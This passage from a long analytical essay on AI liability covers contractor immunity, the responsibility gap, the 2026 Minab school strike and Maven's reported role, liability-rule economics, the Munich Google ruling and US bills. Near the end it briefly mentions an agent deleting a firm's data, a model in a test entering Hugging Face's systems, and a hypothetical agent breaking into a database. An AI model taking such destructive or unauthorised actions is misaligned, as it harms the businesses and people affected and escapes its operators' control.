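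The defence does not usually cover a standard commercial product or a feature the specifications left open. Suppose the military buys a model that identifies targets and specifies only its speed and file formats. If the model treats a ten-year-old label as current, *Boyle* would probably not protect the developer, because the government did not choose that feature. The defence would be strong if the military had been told of the danger and still ordered the developer to remove a warning about old data.

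In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broader protection that several appeals courts had given contractors in war zones. A Taliban operative employed through a Fluor subcontractor had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, and an injured soldier sued Fluor for failing to supervise the operative. The Court voted six to three to let the claim continue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged failures. It reasoned that the combat exception could at most protect a contractor when the conduct in dispute was really the military's own.

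After *Hencely*, an AI developer would struggle to claim immunity just because someone used its product in a war. But the injured person in that case was an American soldier. A developer sued by a civilian in the target area could still cite *Koohi* to argue that it owed the civilian no duty of care. The majority did not mention *Koohi*, so the strength of that argument is uncertain. Congress could also restore broader protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes.

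In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito raises a problem with dividing liability. If both the military and Fluor were careless, Fluor might have to pay all the compensatory damages under joint liability, because nobody can sue the military. An AI developer could likewise have to pay all the damages for a targeting error, even if the commander was far more at fault.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued that more autonomous machines could leave nobody who can fairly be blamed. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias wrote that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, and that the makers and operators of learning machines may be unable to predict what the machines will do.

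Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the military that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

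One reply is that a commander can be responsible for sending a weapon without predicting each choice the weapon makes. Johannes Himmelreich made an argument of this kind in 2019. If the commander knows that the aircraft cannot reliably recognise surrender, sending it where soldiers are likely to surrender is itself careless.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offered a different reply in 2016, comparing weapons to bridges. Engineers are to blame if a bridge is less reliable than it should be. If it meets a reasonable standard and still collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame, but that does not make building bridges wrong. The comparison is helpful for rare technical failures, but it is less comforting when one group sets the acceptable level of risk and another, such as civilians in an enemy's country, bears it.

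These replies mostly answer the moral argument. The legal gap is harder to close because a careless deployment is usually not a war crime. The gap can also arise without an autonomous system. In the market example, a person approved every step, but there may still be nobody to convict and no court where the families can sue.

### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate humanitarian law without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. Crootof proposed filling this gap by making states financially liable for "war torts", with strict liability for autonomous weapons. War crimes law would continue to punish guilty individuals. A 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

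Under the broader version, the families of the 40 shoppers would have to prove that the strike killed their relatives, but not who failed to update the database or that anyone was careless. The state would then have a financial reason to keep its target data current. It could try to recover money from a supplier whose software caused the error.

The proposal meets some of the objections in *Koohi*. It would cover civilians generally rather than compensate only a few victims, and individual service members would not have to pay. But it might make commanders more cautious, which is partly its purpose. A rich state might also decide that it can afford to pay for civilian deaths, so the payments could not replace prosecutions for deliberate attacks.

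The greatest obstacle is getting states to accept the scheme. The states that carry out the most air strikes would expect to pay the most, and the United States and Russia have so far opposed even negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

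## Tracing the errors behind the 2026 Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the school day. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Other counts range from 156 (Amnesty International) to 182 (Iranian state media). As with the food market in the earlier example, a US database apparently still listed the building as a military site.

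Most of the public information about the cause comes from anonymous officials. In March the Pentagon opened a formal inquiry, led by a general outside the chain of command of those involved, according to Lawfare. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first report in April to US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final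 Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### From naval base to target

The school's building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to establish that a fence separating the building from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out. This is the most certain step in the chain because anyone can check the images.

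An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times reported this, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and Bloomberg later reported the same. Neither the Times nor Bloomberg published the note. The target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reportedly reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

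The stale entry is the best-supported of the failures. People briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still had the school coded as a military target when it passed the data to CENTCOM. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* separately cites a person familiar with those findings, who said CENTCOM used target coordinates based on the old data. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how that data had reached CENTCOM.

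CNN reported in July that commanders had a chance to catch the problem. Its three sources said senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Two sources told Cohen that commanders went ahead for "expediency" (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). This account comes from one news organisation's anonymous sources, and the warnings they described concerned the age of the intelligence in general, not a school in Minab.

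The evidence for the next steps comes mainly from a September Bloomberg investigation, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that Palantir's Maven Smart System included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an openly partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, reports that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

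Bloomberg's sources also said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Erfan says CENTCOM's specialist team was cut from ten people to one. The cuts are better established than their effect on this strike, since NPR had already reported in March (carried by Michigan Public, 2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had scaled back the Pentagon's civilian-protection office.

Nobody has publicly identified the person who approved the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) reports that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether CENTCOM used an optional procedure for vetting the underlying intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg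 also described Maven as informing a human decision.

The evidence about the launch is stronger. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use them. The UN mission found that the school was "the intended point of impact" and that two missiles hit it, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Just Security had earlier described three strikes on the compound. If the mission is right, the missiles hit their assigned target, so the error lay in choosing it. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, although Shalev reports that Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

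### Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's

In March, Semafor's headline blamed humans and not AI. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI among several causes.

| | Albergotti's sources, March | Bloomberg's sources, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign | People involved in the internal review |
| How the site was chosen | Probably from a list compiled over decades | Maven recommended it, using records that labelled it military |
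| What went wrong | Analysts missed changes in images and public information about the school | Old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI |
| What AI did | Mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones like this | Contributed, but did not order the attack |

Both accounts could be largely true. Analysts may have put the base on the list years ago, and Maven may have picked it from that list in February. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which fits either account.

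Whether Maven contributed is disputed, and Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know. They had worked on the review of this strike, while much of Albergotti's account describes how the military normally selects fixed targets. But they were anonymous, and officers who approved a bad target have a reason to blame the software.

Palantir has the opposite incentive. It told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to Erfan, Palantir later gave Maven the ability to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it does not prove the earlier version was defective, and American courts generally refuse to treat later improvements as proof of fault.

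Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. That depends on what information the AI can access. It might well have caught the error if it had searched Iranian business listings, where Reuters found the school, but if it had received only the old military label, it would have had no evidence that the label was wrong.

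The role of Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude recommended the school, so there is little basis so far for a claim against Anthropic.

### Classifying the failures

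| Reported failure | Kind of error | Would correcting it have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Human input error: missing information, because the tools were not connected | Probably, if someone had then updated the entry |
| The entry still labelled the school military | Human input error: stale information | Almost certainly |
| Commanders bypassed the warnings | Missed check | Probably, if re-vetting included a recent image |
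| Maven recommended the site | Possibly a reasoning flaw | Uncertain |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | Missed check | Only if they would otherwise have examined the site |
| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Missed check | Possibly |

None of these accounts describes a perception error by software. Albergotti's sources say analysts overlooked changes in satellite images, but in this pipeline a person's misreading counts as a human input error if it leaves the database wrong. A perception error would have occurred if Maven's image software had processed a recent picture and failed to recognise the playground.

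Maven's recommendation is harder to classify. If Maven received only a location and a military label, its output followed from a bad input. But CNN's sources said the warnings were in "critical databases". If Maven could read those warnings, or the date of the last review, it had enough information to flag the site as doubtful, and recommending it anyway would be a reasoning flaw. If the connection between the systems left that information out, whoever designed the connection would be at fault.

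The stale entry passes the but-for test most clearly. Military experts told Albergotti that CENTCOM would have removed the site from its list if anyone had identified it as a school. It is much less certain that Maven's recommendation passes, because an IRGC naval base was an obvious target that officers could have chosen without any software. But US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If staff had needed hours instead of minutes to prepare each list, they might have left Minab for a later day, and perhaps someone would have looked at the site again.

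The missing civilian-harm review would have required time as well as skill. If each of 1,000 targets needed ten minutes with a recent satellite image, a team of ten could finish in about 17 hours each, or two working days. One person would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The order for the assault reportedly came only in the last days of February. The full team could have checked the targets, though it might still have missed the school.

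Several of the missed checks could each be a but-for cause, since any one of them would have stopped the strike if it had worked. This does not apply to checks that relied on the same bad entry, such as a legal review.

The second missile needs a separate but-for test. According to the UN mission, it struck shortly after the first and hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first explosion. If someone could have seen the result of the first strike and stopped the second, failing to do so would be a but-for cause of only the deaths from the second strike. If the crew had already launched both missiles and could not divert the second, no one could have stopped it after seeing the result of the first.

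### Records that could settle the dispute

The holders in this table are the likely ones, given each organisation's role.

| Question | Record needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the entry stay wrong? | The entry's edit history and the images reviewers used | DIA |
| Who could see the 2019 note? | The note and the tool's access log | The agency that ran the tool |
| What did the warnings cover, and who read them? | The messages, with times and recipients | CENTCOM |
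| Why did Maven recommend the site? | Its inputs, outputs, settings and software version | CENTCOM, and perhaps Palantir |
| Who approved the strike, and what did they see? | The target file, legal advice and approval log | CENTCOM |
| Could anyone have stopped the second missile? | Launch times and mission data | US Navy |

With these records, investigators could replay Maven's part of the process. They could run the February version once with the school's label corrected and once with the old label plus a warning about its age. If Maven stopped recommending the site only when the label changed, the age of the data probably did not affect its recommendations. Palantir has since modified the software, so this test is possible only if someone kept the old version. A replay could not establish what officers would have done without Maven, so the approval logs and interviews would still matter.

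One of CNN's sources said that CENTCOM has "locked down" the interviews and that only a handful of officers can read them. By early July, nobody had ordered the in-depth assessment that the DIA usually does after a strike. The sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, but a US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's assessment. There are good reasons to keep the DIA from judging its own database, but they don't justify withholding the evidence from Congress. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported one of several requests for the findings.

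The UN mission had much less evidence. It wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply, according to Shalev, and could not enter Iran. It relied on interviews, satellite images, video and munitions analysis, and its chair, Sara Hossain, acknowledged that the findings captured only part of the violations, as recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). That evidence is good for establishing what hit the school but much weaker for establishing what an officer at CENTCOM knew beforehand.

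President Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". If the records survive, they could probably resolve most of these questions, but the government whose conduct is in dispute holds them.

### Two views of the law

State responsibility requires a breach of international law, and Just Security and the UN mission both found serious problems under international humanitarian law. Just Security considers the strike a breach of the principle of distinction on its face, unless the American exception for reasonable mistakes applies. It also finds the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the target was fixed and public images showed its use as a school. Amnesty reached a similar conclusion about precautions.

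Just Security and the UN mission disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. Just Security argues that a targeting mistake caused by a stale database falls well short of the intent and knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. The UN mission found that the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted "wilfully", which it took to include recklessness (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The mission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court would need.

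News reports differ on which crime the mission named. Anzalone and Shalev both quote "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Either crime would require more than an ordinary mistake. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats wilfully attacking civilian objects and attacking indiscriminately as separate ways of committing a war crime.

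The warnings CNN reported could decide the matter. Just Security's analysis, which relies on the inquiry's preliminary findings, does not discuss them. It considered command responsibility unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. A general message that the target data was years old is less specific, but it would still have alerted commanders that some of their targets might no longer be military. The risk was familiar. Just Security notes that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Ignoring such a message to save time looks closer to recklessness than to an innocent mistake, which supports the mission's case. But it does not establish that anyone knew the building was a school, so Just Security's conclusion about the Rome Statute remains persuasive.

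Just Security considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. The messages could support that charge if they show which officers had a duty to re-vet the targets and knew that nobody had done it.

The UN mission urged the United States to compensate the victims in full, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Under the reasoning in *Koohi*, an American court would probably dismiss a negligence suit by the families against the government, and a suit against Palantir would face the same objection. The families may therefore have to rely on a voluntary payment, like the one the United States made to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

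## Choosing a liability rule for AI harms

American courts may never hear a claim from the families in Minab, but for most civilian harms lawmakers can choose who pays. Their choice affects how careful people are and how much a victim must prove about the pipeline.

### Who takes care under each rule

Suppose a builder uses an AI tool to plan where to drill, and bad plans damage the neighbours' pipes. The expected harm to the neighbours is $100 per use. The builder can spend $20 to check each plan, which reduces the expected harm by $40. The developer can improve the tool at a cost of $30 per use, which reduces the expected harm by $50.

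| Who takes care | Cost of care | Harm left | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| User only | $20 | $60 | $80 |
| Developer only | $30 | $50 | $80 |
| Both | $50 | $10 | $60 |

The total is lowest when both take care, but some rules give only one of them a reason to.

| Rule | User checks? | Developer makes the fix? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Only the user is liable | Yes | No | $80 |
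| Only the developer is liable | No | Yes | $80 |
| Negligence for both | Yes | Yes | $60 |
| Strict liability for the developer, which can recover from a careless user | Yes | Yes | $60 |

Under negligence, if the developer makes the fix but the user skips the check, only the user is careless and owes the neighbours $50, so spending $20 on the check is cheaper. If the user checks but the developer skips the fix, the developer owes $60, so spending $30 on the fix is cheaper. If both take care, neither is negligent, and the neighbours bear the remaining $10 loss.

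In the last row, the developer pays for all the harm but can recover from a careless user the $40 that a check would have prevented, so the user checks. The developer makes the fix because it would rather pay $30 plus $10 than $60. The total is the same as under negligence, but the neighbours get full compensation.

Who bears the last $10 also affects how much people use the tool. If each use is worth $55 to the user and developer together, under negligence they would spend $50 on care and go ahead, although the true cost is $60. Under strict liability they would bear the whole $60 and stop.

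These results hold only if the parties and the court know what each precaution costs and saves, and if everyone can pay the damages they owe. A user who could pay only a tenth of any award would save just $4 in expected damages by spending $20 on a check, so would skip it.

The example also leaves out private deals. If the user alone were liable but could see whether the developer had made the fix, the user would pay up to $50 extra for the better tool. The developer would then make the fix, and the total would fall to $60.

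### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. This "least-cost avoider" is easy to identify when one precaution makes the other unnecessary. Suppose the builder's check and the developer's fix would catch the same mistakes, which would otherwise cause $50 of harm. The total cost would be $70 with the check alone, $80 with the fix alone, and $100 with both. The builder would be the least-cost avoider, and making only the developer liable would waste $10.

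The idea is less useful when different precautions prevent different mistakes, as in the dosing case. The nurse could prevent the weight error at the lowest cost, but only the camera's developer could improve how the camera reads labels.

The cheapest avoider can also change as a product spreads. A one-time fix that costs $3 million comes to $30 per use over 100,000 uses but $3 per use over a million, while the user still pays for every check.

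### A model of experts who rely on AI

Users can rarely see how much care a developer took. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, examine what follows from this. In their model, an expert such as a surgeon chooses between a safe option and a more rewarding one that may seriously harm a client, and an AI system recommends one of them. With probability ρ, the system's information is sound and its assessment is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its assessment is no better than a coin toss. The chance that it is right is therefore:

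ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2

The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. The developer can pay to increase ρ, but the expert cannot observe whether the developer has done so.

If the expert is liable, the expert checks whenever checking is worth the effort. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but less than is ideal, and the expert often checks too little. One exception is that an expert who worries about their reputation may avoid a moderately accurate system altogether, because they expect that they would not bother to check it.

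De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding the expert liable can be better only if it leads the expert to check and the system starts out moderately accurate. In one of their numerical examples, this range runs from a ρ of about 0.14 to about 0.65. At 0.65, the system is right about 82% of the time. Above that level, making the developer liable is better because the improvement in the system is worth more than the lost checks, even though a liable expert would keep checking until ρ reached about 0.89.

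In the model, a liable developer may invest less in preventing hallucinations when experts get better at catching them, because the experts' checks already reduce its expected damages.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert checked. This rule weakens the case for putting all the liability on the expert, but some experts would check just to pass on liability. The court would also need proof that the expert had checked, such as the approval records in a trace.

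This is a theory, not a study of real accidents. It assumes that there is only one developer and that everyone can pay the damages they owe. It supports shifting liability towards developers as AI improves, but its thresholds come from invented numbers, so a legislature could not use them to decide when to act.

### Ordinary negligence

Defenders of negligence want people to pay only when they could reasonably have done better. Negligence gives every party a reason to take care, as in the builder's example, and lets courts adapt to new technology without a new statute. Herbosch argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and needs only targeted changes to existing law. One such change would be to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that claimants in such cases would not have to prove carelessness.

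The main objection is the cost of proof. In the dosing case, the family would need experts on hospital procedure, cameras and language models. If those experts cost $200,000 and the family's loss was $100,000, nobody would sue, and the threat of liability would not make anyone more careful.

Herbosch replies that courts already deal with uncertain causation. In medical malpractice cases, they have to decide what to do when nobody knows whether better treatment would have cured the patient. This answers the claim that AI makes causation impossible to judge, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about cost, since malpractice claims are also expensive to prove.

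### Strict liability for developers

Supporters of strict liability argue that the firm that profits from a risky system should pay for its failures, because the firm knows the most about the system and can spread the cost across its customers. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to find out which engineer made a mistake, or whether anyone did.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most advanced, or "frontier", models. It would treat developing them as an "abnormally dangerous activity", the category American courts use for work such as blasting. Victims would not have to prove a defect. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, each would be liable for the whole loss and could then seek payment from the others according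 to how much each had contributed to causing the harm. The bill would not cover the dosing accident, which injured one child.

The usual objection is that developers would pay for other people's carelessness. A hospital that owed nothing would have less reason to train its nurses, as in the $80 outcome in the builder's example. Letting the developer recover money from a careless hospital restores the $60 outcome, but only if the developer can prove what the hospital did. The firms that hold the records then argue over components after the victim has been paid.

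Developers might also use contracts to pass the cost to customers who cannot prevent the harm. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, based on product liability, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses.

### Making deployers answer as employers do

Security researcher Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, so it should be equally liable if it uses AI instead. Otherwise, Schneier writes, firms would have an incentive to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper systems that also free them from liability.

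This rule would be simple for the victim's family, who could sue the hospital for the overdose just as if a human pharmacist had prepared the infusion, without identifying the faulty component. The court would still need a standard for judging the software, because employers are vicariously liable only when an employee has done something wrong. It could ask whether a human who gave the same dose would have been careless. That question is easy to answer for a 1,320 mg overdose, but much harder for a pattern in a scan that no human could have seen.

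The most serious problem with holding deployers liable is that many cannot inspect or improve the models they use. A small clinic would pay for harm caused by a flaw that only the developer could fix. Supporters can reply that the clinic chose the tool, can stop using it, and can claim against its supplier, although the supplier's standard terms may limit that claim.

National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes nearly the opposite approach in the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. Under the bill, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent.

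### Leaving responsibility with the user or approver

The case for this rule is that users know things nobody else does. The nurse could see the scale, and the builder knows the site. Users also decide whether to rely on the system, and someone who expects to be liable for the result will probably read the output more carefully. This argument is good when an error is easy to see and correct.

Tschider objects that companies can use the person in the loop as a liability shield. Tschider writes that people "have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems" and argues that liability should move to those outside the loop, who design and test the systems.

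A defender could limit the rule to errors that an ordinary user could detect. The nurse would then be liable for the wrong unit but not for the misread label. But this limited rule is close to negligence, and it would again require establishing which error occurred.

#### The Munich ruling on Google

A German court refused to make users responsible for checking Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026, some of these summaries described a publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies accused of subscription scams. None of the pages they cited made that connection, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and the first article cited did not mention the publisher.

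Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The Munich Regional Court rejected this defence on 28 May. It held that the summaries were Google's own statements and that they made sense on their own, so readers had no particular reason to check them. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if readers had to verify every answer.

The court's reasoning also resembled an economist's search for the least-cost avoider. Google could have compared the summary with its sources but did not, even after the publisher complained. One check by Google could prevent every later reader from being misled about the publisher, while a reader who checks corrects only their own belief. Readers also have little reason to check, because they do not bear the harm to the publisher's reputation.

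The ruling is a preliminary injunction and awarded no damages. The court rejected two of the publisher's complaints and left open whether Google must check summaries before anyone complains. Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related case.

Compliance could be expensive. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's summaries and calculates that this means 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The real number must be lower, because the calculation assumes every search produces a summary. Even so, Google might reasonably show fewer summaries about named people and businesses to avoid the cost of checking each one.

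### No-fault compensation

Under a no-fault scheme, injured people receive compensation without having to prove that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. New Zealand has had such a scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, and in return bars most lawsuits for damages over them. Defenders argue that victims need money soon after an injury, and that too much of the money in lawsuits goes to lawyers and experts. In the dosing case, the family would have to show only that the infusion made the child ill.

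A scheme limited to AI would need a further test of whether AI was involved, which could be difficult to apply when a nurse and a model both contributed to an injury. A fund for all medical injuries would not need that test.

People may be less careful if someone else pays for the harm. In the earlier example, a $20,000 device prevented an expected loss of $50,000 a year at one hospital. If 100 hospitals shared the cost of a fund equally, the hospital that bought the device would save only $500 a year in contributions. It would therefore be better off not buying the device, even though this would be worse for patients.

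One remedy is to charge more to hospitals and developers whose systems cause more injuries. Another is to let the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, as the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 does for crashes caused by self-driving cars. Both remedies require evidence about what went wrong, but the insurer has to find it instead of the victim's family, and an insurer that handles hundreds of similar claims can afford better experts.

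Insurers can plan for scattered accidents much more easily than for many injuries at once. A faulty update to a model that 1,000 hospitals use, for example, could injure patients at all of them on the same day. A fund for AI harms would therefore probably need reinsurance or government backing.

### How much each rule requires victims to prove

| Rule | What the family must prove in the dosing case | When evidence about components still matters |
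|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Who was careless, and that this caused the overdose | From the start |
| Strict developer liability | That a particular developer's system caused the overdose | When that developer seeks money from others |
| Employer-style liability | That the hospital's pipeline gave a dose no careful person would have given | When the hospital claims against suppliers |
| User or approver responsibility | That the nurse entered the weight or a pharmacist approved the dose | When that person argues that the error was undetectable |
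| No-fault compensation | That the infusion caused the illness | When the insurer sets premiums or recovers its payment |

Strict liability simplifies a victim's case less when a pipeline has several developers. The family would still have to show whether the camera or the planning model caused the overdose, unless the law made the integrator liable for the whole system. Employer-style liability avoids this problem because there is usually one deployer and the victim knows who it is.

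### The debate in the United States

The White House has favoured lawsuits over new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law usually requires proof of carelessness or a defect, but Bessent's statement sounds like strict liability. Stanciuc also cites Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that current law may leave nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

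By December, the administration was no longer relying on lawsuits alone. Its Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The auditors' reports could also help claimants by showing which dangers a developer knew about.

Members of Congress have proposed several rules, none of which is law.

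| Proposal | Who would be liable | Basis of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Trump America AI Act (draft) | Developers and deployers | Breach of a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm to third parties, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers | Unintended actions by a model against third parties |

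The first two are close to negligence. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act as moving towards product liability, but a duty to prevent foreseeable harm would still require a victim to prove what the developer should have done. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in October, goes further and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

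The SAFE AI Act would apply most clearly to cases like the July intrusions. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and nobody seems to have intended the model to enter Hugging Face's systems. If the Act imposed strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless in isolating the model.

Other cases would be harder. PocketOS was using the agent that deleted its data, so it might not count as a third party, but the rental businesses that depended on it might. In the dosing case, the child was certainly a third party, but a court would have to decide whether skipping a check is an "action". If a user tells an agent to get some data "by any means" and it breaks into a database, the developer will argue that the user intended the break-in. The trace would be important evidence because it would contain the user's exact words.

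The sponsors released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the proposal as a floor that states could exceed. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft from September would instead have overridden state AI laws and imposed a duty of care on AI firms. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
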